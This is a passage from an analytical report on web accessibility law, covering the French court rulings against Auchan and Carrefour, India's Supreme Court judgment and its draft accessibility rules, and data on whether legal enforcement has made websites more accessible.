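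The words "as far as possible" limit that last argument. A directive can't impose duties directly on a private company, so the associations need a French law that covers Auchan. The judge recognised that the accessibility laws had achieved less for visually impaired people than they aimed to, but did not think this justified setting the threshold aside. An interim judge also has some reason to be cautious about imposing a disputed duty before a full trial. Still, the associations' reading is better, because the Lille court's interpretation would mean the new article added very little for online shops. Those above the €250 million threshold were already covered, and those below it would remain exempt.

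Auchan is one of France's largest retailers, but the judge considered only the subsidiary's turnover. If higher courts accept this approach, a large group could avoid the duty by having a smaller company run its website.

### Carrefour and the 71 per cent audit

A month later, on 4 June 2026, the court in Caen ruled the other way, against Carrefour France. The company was large enough for either law to apply and did not deny that it had to make its online shop accessible. It argued that it had largely done so, citing an audit it had commissioned that showed 71.21 per cent conformity under the RGAA.

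An RGAA statement gives two percentages, the share of applicable criteria that the site meets and an average across the pages tested, which is usually higher. A site that met 47 out of 66 applicable criteria would score 71.21 per cent on the first measure. Picard's statement gives 41 per cent for the first and 57 per cent for the second. Only a site that meets every applicable criterion counts as fully compliant, so Carrefour's score was not a pass.

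The percentage also doesn't show how serious the faults are, because every criterion has the same weight. A shop that failed one of 66 criteria would score more than 98 per cent whether the fault was an unlabelled "Pay" button that prevented blind customers from buying anything or some text that was slightly too pale.

Carrefour argued that the court should consider only whether disabled people could actually use the service. The court disagreed, holding that the site had to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, and that this required checking each criterion separately. In a passage translated by Taylor Wessing, it said that the site "cannot be merely a little accessible, it must be fully accessible". The main evidence against Carrefour was the audit it had offered in its defence, which showed missing image descriptions, poor contrast, badly labelled links and incompatibility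 with assistive technology.

Carrefour also argued that complete accessibility was hard to maintain because its site changed every day. According to Silktide (2026), the court treated accessibility as an "obligation of result", meaning that a company has to achieve it and can't defend itself by showing that it tried. A company that chooses to measure itself with the RGAA has to meet all the applicable criteria. *France’s major court decision supporting digital accessibility under the EAA* (Luken, 2026) reports that the associations compared this to a staircase, which needs a handrail along every step.

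This is much stricter than American law. Under the Caen court's reasoning, showing prices in grey (#777777) text on a white background would put a French supermarket in breach, but the same text would not have helped Robles's case against Domino's.

The ruling also gives a voluntary standard more force than the EU's presumption of conformity does. Under that presumption, meeting a harmonised standard is good evidence of compliance, but failing to meet part of it is not supposed to prove non-compliance. The Caen court came close to saying that it does, at least for a company that has chosen to measure itself against the standard.

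Carrefour had a reasonable point about constant change. A large shop that adds products every day will probably have a fault somewhere, so if the test is 100 per cent compliance, almost every retailer breaks the law at some time and enforcement depends heavily on whom the associations decide to sue. The H&R Block decree dealt with this problem more practically by regulating how the company tested and repaired its site. But Carrefour's faults affected basic parts of its site, not just a few new pages, and the company would probably have lost under a more forgiving test too.

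The use of Carrefour's audit could discourage honest testing. Large French companies can't stop publishing their results, because the 2005 law requires them to display their level of compliance. But they choose and pay their auditors, and after this ruling they have more reason to prefer a lenient one. The associations reduced this problem in the Auchan case by doing their own audit with disabled testers.

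### The penalty, the deadline and the cases still open

The court gave Carrefour six months to comply fully and set a penalty of €500 for each day of delay after that. It awarded the associations a provisional €10,000 in damages, plus their costs. They had also asked the court to suspend the website and app, but it refused because this would have shut out every other customer too.

A penalty of €500 a day comes to €182,500 a year, or about 64 seconds of Carrefour's worldwide revenue, which Silktide puts at about €90 billion a year. The Norwegian health portal's penalty was around nine times higher. The publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably matter more to Carrefour than the money.

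If the six months ran from the date of the order, they ended on 4 December 2026. It is not yet clear whether Carrefour met the deadline. The company had said that it planned to reach 100 per cent by the end of the year and might appeal. If it finished on 31 December, it would be 27 days late and face a maximum penalty of €13,500.

To collect this kind of penalty in France, the associations would have to go back to a judge, who would decide the amount and could reduce it if Carrefour had made a serious effort or faced real difficulties. The strict test would help the associations at that stage, because a single unmet criterion would show that the site still wasn't fully accessible.

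The Caen ruling doesn't resolve the dispute about Auchan. The court based its order on the Consumer Code, which suggests that the new article can apply independently of the older law. But the lawyer Simon Parier, in an analysis that Silktide cites, points out that Carrefour's turnover is above €250 million, so the older law would have required it to comply anyway.

The associations appealed the Auchan decision to the court of appeal in Douai within two days, and no outcome is known so far. The appeal ruling will matter most to businesses that are too large for the EAA's exemption but have a turnover below €250 million. The appeal judges could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether France may keep the higher threshold. The Commission could also take France to that court for failing to carry out the directive properly, but this usually takes years.

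The Leclerc case was due to be heard in Créteil, near Paris, on 22 September 2026, and as of June the Picard case had no hearing date. The results of both are unknown. Leclerc's statement claimed 50 per cent conformity after an audit in 2023, and Picard's figure is 41 per cent, so neither company would do well under the test the Caen court applied to Carrefour.

Silktide expects both companies to be too large to use Auchan's defence, but this is uncertain, at least for Leclerc. Silktide relies on the Leclerc group's revenue of about €60 billion, whereas the Lille court counted only the turnover of the company that the associations had sued. If the court in Créteil does the same, it will count the turnover of the company that runs Leclerc's online shop, not that of the whole group.

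## India's Supreme Court and the order for mandatory standards

On paper, private companies in India have had to follow an accessibility standard for websites since June 2017, eight years before the European Accessibility Act took effect. In November 2024 the Supreme Court found that the rules containing the standard were largely advisory and ordered the national government to write binding ones within three months. The government published a draft for digital products and services in July 2026 but does not appear to have issued a final version yet.

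### From government guidelines to IS 17802

The government began with its own websites, issuing the Guidelines for Indian Government Websites in 2009 as advice to its departments. The guidelines drew on WCAG, and Prokerala's *Govt showcases India's digital accessibility initiatives to UN disability rights expert* (2026) describes the current edition as aligned with WCAG 2.1 Level AA.

Parliament then passed the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act in 2016 to implement the United Nations disability convention. The Act came into force in April 2017, and five of its sections matter here.

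| Section | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 40 | The national government must write rules setting accessibility standards, including standards for information and communication technology |
| 44 | Authorities must refuse building permission and completion certificates for new buildings that break those rules |
| 45 | Existing public buildings must meet the rules within five years |
| 46 | Service providers, public and private, must meet the rules within two years |
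| 89 | Anyone who breaks the Act or its rules faces a fine of up to 10,000 rupees (about $100) the first time, and 50,000 to 500,000 rupees after that |

The Act contains no technical standard, so a shop with an unlabelled payment button risks a fine only if the rules under section 40 require a label. The Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment published those rules in June 2017 as the *Rights of Persons with Disabilities Rules, 2017*. Rule 15(1) said that every establishment "shall comply" with a list of standards. For websites, the list named the government's own guidelines and required documents to be in ePUB format or in PDFs with machine-readable text.

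The law firm Nishith Desai Associates points out that the Act defines "establishment" to include private bodies. A private business such as a shoe shop therefore had until June 2019 to make its website follow a manual written for government departments. LFLegal notes that the two-year deadline passed without full compliance.

The government had also promised standards for other services within six months, but it took almost six years to add one for technology in general. In May 2023 it amended Rule 15 to include IS 17802, a standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards. Part 1 contains the requirements and Part 2 explains how to test them. According to SCC Online (2023), the amendment covers websites, apps, technology-based public services and everyday electronic goods. LFLegal says the Indian standards were meant to align with the European standard EN 301 549 and WCAG 2.1, so the shoe shop's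 #777777 text on a white background should fail in India too.

### A petition about roads and buses

Rajive Raturi, a blind man who worked for a human rights organisation in Delhi, went to the Supreme Court of India in 2005. His requests, listed in *Rajive Raturi v. Union of India and Others*, concerned roads and transport. He wanted traffic lights that make a sound when it is safe to cross, guiding blocks on pavements, and Braille timetables at bus stops.

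In December 2017, the Court found a right to accessibility in the constitutional right to life, which Indian judges interpret broadly. One of its precedents was a 1986 case about poor villagers in the hills of Himachal Pradesh, for whom the Court had said "access to road is access to life itself". The 2017 judgment set eleven action points for the national and state governments that went beyond transport to cover government buildings and digital technology.

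Getting governments to act was much harder. According to the Court's 2024 judgment in *Rajive Raturi v. Union of India & Ors*, most states missed a three-month deadline to report on their progress. In July 2018 the judges complained that the national government's report lacked important details, and prescribed a common format. By January 2019 every state had replied, but many of the replies were incomplete or ignored the format. The judges called the states' attitude "indifferent" and threatened to summon the most senior civil servant of any state that still failed to comply.

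In November 2023 the Court asked the Centre for Disability Studies at NALSAR, a law university, to find out how much had changed. Only 14 states and three of the smaller union territories answered the centre's questions, while 14 states and five territories did not. The centre also collected surveys and personal testimony from disability organisations. Of 30 High Court benches analysed, only two had tactile strips to guide blind visitors and interpreters for deaf ones.

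The evidence on websites was thinner. The report described job portals that blind applicants could not use. A survey of sports facilities found that 25 per cent of their websites and 7.1 per cent of their apps were fully accessible. The survey's percentages all fit a sample of 28, so the 7.1 per cent may represent just two apps.

### Why the Court rejected Rule 15(1)

When the case came back for judgment in November 2024, the opposing lawyers agreed on the main legal question. Colin Gonsalves, for Raturi, argued that the word "shall" in Rule 15 made every listed standard mandatory, and the government's lawyer conceded that the framework was mandatory. The law university disagreed with both in its report, arguing that Rule 15 was invalid because it supplied guidelines for self-regulation when the Act required binding rules.

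The Court accepted the report's argument. Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for three judges, began with the Act, which requires the government to make rules and sets deadlines for compliance and penalties for people who don't comply. Parliament had clearly intended to compel compliance. Although Rule 15(1) used the word "shall", he also examined the documents it listed, which by then numbered seventeen.

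Most of the guidelines gave advice. Those for buildings ran to more than 400 pages and used phrases such as "recommend" and "it is desirable". The port guidelines were "illustrative" by their own description, and under the airport guidelines, success was expected to come over time. Some documents also contradicted one another. Almost all had different requirements for accessible toilets, so an airport could not tell which measurements it would be punished for ignoring.

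A ministry's rules under an Act must stay within what the Act provides. Parliament had asked for mandatory standards and the ministry had produced recommendations, so the Court held that Rule 15(1) was beyond the ministry's powers (*ultra vires*). In Abbott and colleagues' terms for soft and hard law, the ministry had attached a word of strong obligation to texts that mostly lacked both obligation and precision.

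The Court wanted the government to separate mandatory minimum standards from more ambitious guidelines. Everyone would have to meet the minimum, or "floor", and those who fell short would face fines. Ministries could keep publishing guidelines for establishments to work towards. "A ceiling without a floor is hardly a sturdy structure," Chandrachud wrote. On a shopping website, the floor might include a label on every button, while advice on writing simpler product descriptions could stay in the guidelines. The government had three months to sort the existing documents, in consultation with disabled people and the law university's centre.

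In the Domino's case, American judges had enforced a general duty without waiting for regulations. The Indian judges thought penalties needed precise rules, which is fairer to businesses but left disabled people waiting. They could at least order the government to write the rules, because under section 40 it "shall" do so.

### The gap after the judgment

The Court's reasoning is convincing for buildings but weaker for websites. The three documents it quoted concerned buildings, ports and airports, and it did not examine the wording of IS 17802. That document is a technical standard with a companion volume on testing, so it looks much more like the mandatory floor the Court wanted than a 400-page design guide does. Chandrachud acknowledged that some of the listed documents were described in their own text as mandatory codes. He could have kept the technology clause and sent the rest back,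 but he held the whole of Rule 15(1) invalid.

He also ordered "progressive compliance" with the existing standards to continue while the government wrote new ones. Fines and other penalties were to follow once the mandatory rules existed. In 2025, a company was therefore supposed to keep working towards IS 17802, but it could have contested a commissioner's fine for falling short on the grounds that the Supreme Court had found the rule invalid.

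Some lawyers and officials still described the law as if the judgment had changed little. Ten months after it, the law firm AZB & Partners (2025) wrote that the 2017 Rules provided a uniform technical benchmark for public and private establishments. In November 2026, according to Prokerala, the technology ministry told a UN expert that IS 17802 had become enforceable in 2023.

The gap may not have harmed disabled people much, because governments had done so little to enforce the old rule. But under Gonsalves's simpler reading, disabled people would have had an enforceable website standard straight away, and two years later they still don't have one that is clearly valid.

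### Identity checks, stockbrokers and a streaming service

Courts and a financial regulator have imposed duties on particular industries and companies. The most important case, *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, concerned the online identity checks that banks and other financial companies must carry out on new customers. In a typical check, the customer has to look into a phone's camera and blink to prove that they are a live person and not a photograph. Some survivors of acid attacks cannot blink, and blind customers may have trouble lining up their face or an identity card with the camera.

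Prasun, an acid attack survivor, and Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought separate petitions that the Court heard together. Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025) explains that they wanted every public and private body running these checks to follow accessibility standards. They also complained that staff and outside agents lacked the training to help blind customers.

In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the petitioners and held that the right to life includes access to digital services. Its twenty directions required regulators to make financial companies follow accessibility standards and accept other ways of proving that a customer is live. Customers could still use paper forms. The Court relied on the Constitution and on regulators' existing power over these companies, so it did not need a valid Rule 15.

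The securities regulator, SEBI, responded with a circular on 31 July 2025. It told the firms it supervises, including stockbrokers and mutual funds, to make their websites and apps accessible, have qualified professionals audit them and fix the faults. It later extended several of the deadlines. Stockbrokers have good reason to take the circular seriously, because they cannot trade without SEBI's registration.

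In July 2026 the Delhi High Court also called for quick steps to make the streaming service ZEE5 comply with accessibility guidelines, according to *Delhi High Court Asks ZEE5 To Make Streaming Platform Accessible* (Thapliyal, 2026). When deaf customers sued Netflix in the United States, the judge first had to decide whether a streaming site could be a "place of public accommodation". That question doesn't arise under the Indian Act, which covers service providers whether or not they have premises.

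A month before the ZEE5 order, the Karnataka High Court issued an accessibility procedure in a case involving a private school. James (2026), in *Karnataka High Court Issues 'Universal Accessibility' SOP*, reports that the procedure extends to hospitals, banks and digital platforms. That is a broad scope for a school case. A company that operates across India could receive different instructions from different High Courts, a risk that national rules would reduce.

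### A missed deadline and a website without a permit

The government's three-month deadline passed in February 2025. It set up six groups to draft standards for different sectors, and their drafts began to appear in July 2025, five months late. One of them was *Draft Non-Negotiable Rules for Products for Persons with Disabilities* (2025), from a group led by Abha Khetarpal and Arun Koormamtharayil. In January 2026 the government published separate draft rules for buildings in its official journal for comment (DEPwD's *Gazette Notification on Draft Rules for Non-Negotiable Accessibility Standards for Buildings* (2026)).

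On 11 February 2026 the petitioners returned to the Supreme Court with objections to the draft on products. The best of them was about enforcement. The 2024 judgment had relied on penalties such as withholding a building's completion certificate, but a website can launch without one. ThePrint's *Has landmark SC order on accessibility for disabled translated on ground?* (2026) reports the petitioners' proposal that the responsible ministry require a company to promise in writing that its product or service meets the rules before allowing it onto the market.

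A housing petition that reached the Court in November 2026 shows the difference. Yadav, in *Plea before Supreme Court flags lack of accessible homes for disabled persons*, reports that Prakash Narayan Andhare, an 82-year-old wheelchair user, asked the judges to stop authorities from certifying inaccessible blocks of flats. If he wins, a developer who builds flats with narrow doorways could have a finished building that nobody may occupy. By contrast, an online shop with an unlabelled checkout could go on selling while a commissioner decided whether to fine it.

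The petitioners' solution could burden small businesses and give officials a power they could abuse, because it would introduce a permit for launching ordinary websites, which India has never required. A signed promise would be less burdensome than an inspection, but a ministry would still have to collect promises from a vast number of websites, many of them foreign.

They also objected that the draft left enforcement to the disability department alone. Rule 15(2) already required each ministry to enforce the standards through the regulators in its field, as SEBI has since done for stockbrokers. The Court told the government to look into all these points and gave it four more months to report.

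### What the July 2026 draft requires

The government published its draft rules for technology in the official gazette on 20 July 2026. They would replace the technology clause of Rule 15(1), and the ministry accepted comments until 19 August, according to Lexplosion's *Proposing mandatory digital accessibility standards for ICT products and services* (2026). The following details come mainly from IndiaLaw's *The New Accessibility Conformance Regime* (2026), the fullest account.

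The draft covers any establishment, in India or abroad, that makes, controls or offers digital products or services for people in India. It lists websites, apps, software, electronic documents and hardware. A French shoe shop whose app takes orders from customers in Delhi would have to meet IS 17802, as a local competitor would.

Establishments with a turnover of at least 5 billion rupees (roughly $50 million) would have to comply within one year of the final rules, and smaller ones within 18 months. Everyone would then have to comply fully within two years. The earlier deadlines apply to the chapters of IS 17802 on websites, documents, software and hardware, so the two-year deadline probably applies to the remaining chapters.

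The draft counts the turnover of a whole group of companies under common control, as long as they offer covered products or services in India. This closes the gap that helped Auchan in France, where the court counted only a subsidiary's turnover. An Indian company would gain little by splitting off its website anyway, because the threshold only determines whether it gets an extra six months.

Every establishment would have to publish a conformance report for each product or service, stating how far it meets each requirement of IS 17802 and how it was tested. The report could use the American template for suppliers, but India would attach much stricter requirements to it. A qualified evaluator would have to prepare or check the report. A manager at director level or above, or a designated officer, would have to sign it and would be responsible for its accuracy. A company that repeated a supplier's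 report without checking it would still be liable.

The establishment must publish the report in a form people can read and another that software can process, such as JSON. A regulator could then compare thousands of reports automatically. The establishment must also retest before releasing any major change and review the report at least every two years.

These provisions deal fairly well with Carrefour's complaint that no shop can keep a constantly changing site perfect. A retailer that adds 200 products a day would report on the system that generates its product pages rather than on every page, although the pages still have to be accessible. Video and social media sites would have to let users add captions and text alternatives, and prompt them to do so when they upload.

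However, the draft gives companies the same reason to hide faults as self-reporting does in Germany and France. A director who signs an honest report that a checkout only partly supports screen readers publicly admits that the company is breaking the law. The draft also allows authorities to act against false reports, but that threat deters companies only if somebody checks the reports.

No government body could buy, deploy, upgrade or renew a product that doesn't comply. Each would have 90 days to write accessibility into its tenders and contracts. IndiaLaw mentions no exception like the one in Section 508 for cases where no product fully conforms. If no payroll system met every requirement of IS 17802, a ministry that followed the rule literally could not even renew its existing one.

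The rules are also severe for small businesses. Neither IndiaLaw nor Lexplosion mentions an exemption for very small firms or a defence of disproportionate burden, although the European Accessibility Act has both. A potter who sells bowls through her own website would apparently have 18 months to obtain a report from a qualified evaluator. If the government keeps that duty, it will probably have to ignore most of the people who break it, even though the rules are supposed to be non-negotiable.

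### Small fines and empty offices

The draft answers only part of the petitioners' point about permits. Where a business already needs a licence, registration or approval, as banks, insurers and stockbrokers do, the authority would have to ask for a conformance report or a promise to comply before granting or renewing it. If the business kept breaking the rules, the regulator could suspend or cancel its registration. An ordinary online shop needs no such licence, so it would only have to publish its report, and the main penalty it would face is a fine.

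The fines are small. The maximum for a repeated offence is 500,000 rupees, which is 0.01 per cent of annual turnover for a company at the 5 billion rupee threshold. The ministry can't raise the maximum by changing the rules, because Parliament fixed it in the Act.

The threat to cancel registrations may also be open to challenge. The Court threw out Rule 15(1) because a ministry must stay within the Act when it makes rules. The Act's own penalties, as the Court listed them, are fines and the refusal of building permits and certificates. A bank that lost its registration could use the Court's reasoning to argue that the ministry had gone beyond the Act by adding a penalty that the Act does not include. The government's best answer would be that the regulator was using powers it already had under banking law.

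The complaint procedure could also be slow. Suppose a blind woman can't pay on a travel company's website. She first has to complain to the company, which has 30 days to respond. She then has 30 days to take the matter to an official in the responsible ministry, who has 45 days to respond, and another 30 days to appeal to a more senior official, who also has 45. If everyone uses the full time, 180 days will pass before she can take the case to a disability commissioner under this procedure. A company that loses would have 90 days to fix the problem.

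The commissioners would impose the fines, but many of their posts were empty. At a hearing on 29 July 2026, nine days after the draft appeared, Raturi's lawyer Rahul Bajaj named ten states and territories without a commissioner, including Delhi, Karnataka and Tamil Nadu (Live Law (2026)). He also pointed out that there was no procedure for collecting the fines. In a separate case the previous month, the Court had asked the government to respond to a petition seeking to make authorities act on commissioners' recommendations (Shrivastava (2026), *Supreme Court Issues Notice To Union On PIL Seeking Stronger Enforcement*).

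Mohanty (2026) reports in *SC tells Centre to discuss disability act with experts* that India had not had a full-time national Chief Commissioner since 2019. The top civil servant in the disability department was doing the job in addition to their own. Section 40 requires the government to consult the Chief Commissioner when it writes accessibility rules. The disability department writes those rules, so it was in effect consulting its own head.

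The judges ordered the national government and the states to fill these posts within four weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Tells Centre to Plug Gaps in Disability Accessibility Rules* (2026) also reports that they told the government to find a way to collect fines and to consider the petitioners' suggestions "threadbare" (in full detail). They did not want to hear about defects after the rules were final. The government's lawyer said the final rules for buildings were ready and awaiting approval.

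### Waiting for the final rules

At the same hearing, the Court gave the government six months to finish all the accessibility rules, so the new deadline is the end of January 2027. The final rules for technology do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. When the technology ministry presented its work to the UN expert on 20 November, it cited the 2023 amendment as the source of IS 17802's legal force and, according to Prokerala's report, did not mention any newer rules.

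The ministry also told her that it had certified the websites or apps of 73 ministries and departments, and that more than 1,800 websites used an accessibility widget the government provides. The widget may help some visitors, but like accessiBe's, it is no substitute for meeting the standard.

If the government publishes the technology rules on the last day the Court allowed and keeps the draft's timetable, large companies will have to comply by late January 2028 and smaller ones by late July 2028. Full compliance will be due in January 2029. Under the 2017 Rules, service providers were supposed to have finished in June 2019.

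## Whether legal enforcement made websites more accessible

India had a web accessibility standard for seven years and did little to enforce it. Even where plaintiffs and regulators have enforced accessibility rules, disabled people don't necessarily find websites easier to use. According to the available measurements, accessibility across the web as a whole has barely improved since 2019. Government sites have done better, but few researchers have tested whether the law was the reason.

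### A million home pages

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, has run an automated checker called WAVE on the home pages of the top million websites every year since 2019. WAVE examines each page's code and counts faults that very probably break WCAG at Level A or AA. The figures below come from WebAIM (2019), WebAIM (2025) and two accounts of the 2026 results: Ott's *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026) and an article in GPSJ, a public-sector magazine.

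| Measure | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with a detected WCAG failure | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Detected errors per page | 59.6 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Elements per page (images, links, buttons and so on) | 782 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Pages with low-contrast text | 85% | 79% | 84% |
| Pages with images missing alternative text | 68% | 56% | 53% |
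| Pages with unlabelled form fields | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Pages with empty buttons | 25% | 30% | 31% |

The failure rate fell by less than two percentage points in seven years, partly because it rose by 1.1 points in 2026. With a million pages, random sampling would move the rate by only a few hundredths of a point, so the rise needs another explanation, although Ott thinks a statistician would treat it as normal variation. The web may have become less accessible, as WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* concludes, or the list of sites may have changed. WebAIM took its 2019 list mainly from a different ranking, so the seven-year comparison is also less exact.

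The failure rate also doesn't show how many faults a page has. A page fails Level AA if it has a single fault, so a home page with one line of grey text (#777777) on white fails, as does one with 200 unlabelled buttons. In 2025, 23 per cent of pages had five or fewer detected errors. If a company repaired 49 of the 50 faults on its home page, its customers would notice, but the failure rate would stay the same.

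Counting errors per page avoids that problem but has another, because pages keep growing. The share of images without alternative text fell from a third in 2019 to less than a fifth in 2025. But the average page grew from 37 images to 59, so a blind visitor still encountered about 11 undescribed images per page, compared with 12 before.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of any particular law, because the sample is worldwide. In 2025, for example, it included about 45,000 Russian sites, and most of their owners have no reason to consider the ADA.

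### What automated checkers miss

A page with no detected errors may still be unusable. An automated checker can't judge whether a description suits its image or confirm that a blind customer could find a pair of shoes, choose a size and pay. In 2019 WebAIM estimated that software could detect only about a quarter of possible WCAG failures. HTTP Archive, which runs its own monthly scan of 17 million sites, cites a British government comparison in which popular tools each found less than half of the errors.

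In 2024, Austria's monitoring bodies ran automated checks of 13 WCAG criteria on 343 public-sector websites, and 4 per cent passed all 13. They also evaluated 23 websites in depth against the full set of criteria. None met them all, and the average site failed 20, according to *Development 2022 to 2024* (2024) by FFG, the Austrian research agency that compiles the results.

In *Norway's Monitoring Report for the EU Web Accessibility Directive (WAD) 2024* (2024), the country's regulator, the Authority for Universal Design of ICT, describes an automated pilot in which 255 public-sector websites scored 91 out of 100 overall. In their own accessibility statements, public bodies reported 82 per cent compliance. That figure was probably lower because the statements covered criteria that software can't test.

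### Government websites in the United States and Europe

Section 508 has bound US federal agencies to a technical standard since 2001, so their websites should show what a long-standing rule can achieve. The General Services Administration's *Findings* reports that in the 2025 fiscal year, only 37 per cent of agencies' most-viewed public web pages, 41 per cent of pages on internal networks and 45 per cent of public videos fully conformed.

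The agencies did their own testing, and each reported results for at most ten public pages. Of 60 agencies, 12 didn't test their top public pages. The year before, the figure for public sites was 23 per cent, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. GSA warns against treating the difference as progress, because fewer organisations responded in 2025 and fewer reported that they lacked the resources to test, which had been scored as zero.

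Federal sites still compare well with others. *A comprehensive evaluation of life sciences data resources reveals significant accessibility barriers* estimates a failure rate of 1.5 per cent for US government websites, 2.9 per cent for scientific journals and 6.3 per cent for research data portals. In WebAIM's scans, the average number of errors on .gov home pages, which include those of state and local governments, fell 36 per cent, from 30.5 in 2019 to 19.6 in 2025. The average for the whole sample fell 14 per cent.

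Section 508 may not have caused this improvement. Errors on pages ending in .edu, mostly those of American colleges and universities, also fell by 36 per cent, from 37.1 to 23.6, although no federal web rule yet required most of them to meet WCAG. General disability law may have pushed universities to improve, or they may have had similar web teams and reasons to care as government agencies did.

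European monitoring of public bodies looks more encouraging. In Austria's in-depth checks, the share of websites that met less than half of the WCAG criteria fell from 51 per cent in 2020–21 to 9 per cent in 2024. But FFG (2024) lists only 23 websites a year from 2022, so the 9 per cent represents two websites.

Sites in the larger automated sample improved less than the results suggest. FFG's figures imply that the average site failed about 4.4 of the 13 criteria in 2022 and 3.7 in 2024. But in October 2023, testers began to count one criterion, on the formal correctness of a page's code, as always met. In 2022, 42 per cent of sites had failed it, so this change alone removes about 0.4 failures per site, more than half of the apparent improvement. The change affects the in-depth results less, because it explains less than one of the roughly four criteria by which the average site improved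 after 2022.

The average Austrian app failed 14 accessibility criteria in 2022 and 15 in 2024. Irish public websites improved, with their average score in simplified reviews rising from 46 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2025 (National Disability Authority, *Ireland's Annual Monitoring Report 2025*, 2025).

### The few tests of cause and effect

Researchers have rarely compared companies that faced a lawsuit with similar companies that didn't. One small study used archived copies of the websites of AOL, Southwest Airlines, Priceline, Claire's and Atlanta's public transport authority from the years around their lawsuits. The researchers scored each home page and the pages one click away for accessibility, then compared the scores with those of a random group of sites and of a similar organisation in the same industry that hadn't been sued. The evidence suggested that the lawsuits had improved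 accessibility at Southwest, Priceline and the transport authority, but it was weaker for AOL and Claire's.

Oddly, Southwest had won its case, while Claire's had signed a settlement promising to make its site accessible. Bad publicity or fear of another lawsuit may have influenced Southwest more than the settlement influenced Claire's, but we can't tell from five cases chosen for convenience.

This study would be harder to repeat today. City Journal's *A Campaign Against Websites* reports that more than 80 per cent of the 500 largest online retailers faced a disability action within five years, so few are left to serve as a comparison group. Those few may have repaired their sites because they saw competitors in court. If so, the lawsuits would have improved sites in both groups, and comparing them would show no effect.

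Repeat lawsuits are poor evidence too. UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024* says that 25 per cent of the companies sued in 2023 had been sued before, and the *2024 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* (2025) says that 48 per cent of the lawsuits in 2024 were against companies that had been sued before. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of lawsuits. The number of companies that have been sued also grows every year, so the share of repeat lawsuits would tend to rise even if many of those companies had fixed their sites.

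The best study of a deadline is Inal and Torkildsby's *Does the law make a difference?* (2025), which tested every Norwegian municipal website with WAVE in 2022, just after the 2023 deadline, and again in 2024. The websites improved significantly, but most still had violations in 2024. Municipalities had been subject to older accessibility rules since 2014, so the study tested a stricter rule rather than a first one. It also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway as councils replaced old websites.

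An earlier survey of 278 public and private sites by the Authority for Universal Design of ICT found that websites built or bought after the 2014 rules scored better than older ones. The same doubt applies here, since better tools for building websites may alone explain the difference.

To test this convincingly, researchers would compare the same sites before and after enforcement, alongside similar sites that the rule didn't cover, and ask disabled people to complete real tasks on them. The delayed American rule for local governments makes this possible, because between 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028 it is due to bind cities of 50,000 people or more but not smaller ones. Researchers could ask screen-reader users to pay a water bill on the websites of cities with 48,000 and 52,000 people, before the first deadline and again a year later. If both groups of websites improved equally, the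 deadline probably wasn't the main cause. The test would tend to understate the law's effect, since small cities will be preparing for their own deadline and may use the same software suppliers, but it would still provide much better evidence than anything available now.

### The United Kingdom without a private-sector standard

British law sets a detailed accessibility standard for public bodies but not for private companies. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* explains that regulations from 2018 require public bodies to make their websites accessible and publish accessibility statements, and that the government monitors compliance. Private companies have only a general duty under the Equality Act 2010 to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. A blind customer can sue, but no rule requires courts to judge the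 website by WCAG, as is also the case under Title III in the United States.

In *Accessibility and the Limits of the Equality Act 2010* (2025), Anna Lawson, a law professor at Leeds, calls this approach "patchy, splintered and heavily dependent on expensive and high-risk litigation by individuals". She says the government's plans to strengthen the rules for private websites appear to have stalled. The UN disability convention, which the UK has ratified, requires states to set and monitor minimum accessibility standards for private as well as public services. In 2013 the UN committee found Hungary in breach because it had done too little to make a private bank's services accessible to blind customers. Lawson wants a separate UK Accessibility Act drawing on the EU and Canadian laws.

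Her case that individuals carry too much of the burden is strong, and it closely resembles the complaint about private lawsuits in the United States. It is less certain that a detailed standard would produce better websites. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, .uk home pages averaged 40 errors, German ones 48 and French ones 53. These figures don't support the British approach, because English-language pages everywhere averaged 40, and WebAIM ran the scan in February, four months before the European Accessibility Act applied.

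A comparison of British and Irish shops before and after June 2025 would be fairer, since they share a language and the new law applies in Ireland but not in Britain. It would have to leave out British shops that sell to customers in the EU, because the law can cover them too.

### Why progress has been slow

Outdated standards are the least convincing explanation. Six kinds of fault account for 96 per cent of the errors WebAIM detects. They include poor contrast and missing alternative text, which WCAG has covered since 1999. Updating WCAG would not help developers who already ignore it. Standards may matter more for apps, which did not improve in Austria.

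Growing complexity explains much more. If pages in 2026 had as many faults per element as they did in 2019, the average page would have about 110 errors instead of 56. Some of that improvement may be illusory, since WebAIM warns that developers also add many layout elements that contain nothing to get wrong. Still, developers seem to be getting better at each part of a page while adding parts almost as fast. The average page grew by 14 per cent between the 2025 and 2026 scans. (GPSJ reports 22.5 per cent in a year, but that matches the growth since 2024.)

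Some of the added code is ARIA, a set of labels that developers can use to tell a screen reader what a custom menu or button does. In 2025, pages that used ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. Complex pages are more likely to need ARIA, so ARIA didn't necessarily cause the difference. But 35 per cent of ARIA menus did create barriers, because developers had left out code that the menus needed.

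Paper compliance means producing the required policies and statements without repairing the site. It surely happens, but many public bodies don't even produce the documents. Only 57 per cent of the Austrian websites and apps checked in 2024 had the legally required accessibility statement, hardly more than in 2020–21. In GSA's *Executive Summary*, about half of US agencies also said they don't routinely test their technology for accessibility.

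Weak enforcement is probably the main reason organisations tolerate faults they know how to fix. American plaintiffs file roughly 5,000 lawsuits over website accessibility a year, so most sites will never face one. Austria's complaints bodies handled 80 complaints in three years. Norway had not begun regular monitoring under the EU directive by the end of 2024, almost two years after the deadline, although it carried out audits under its own law.

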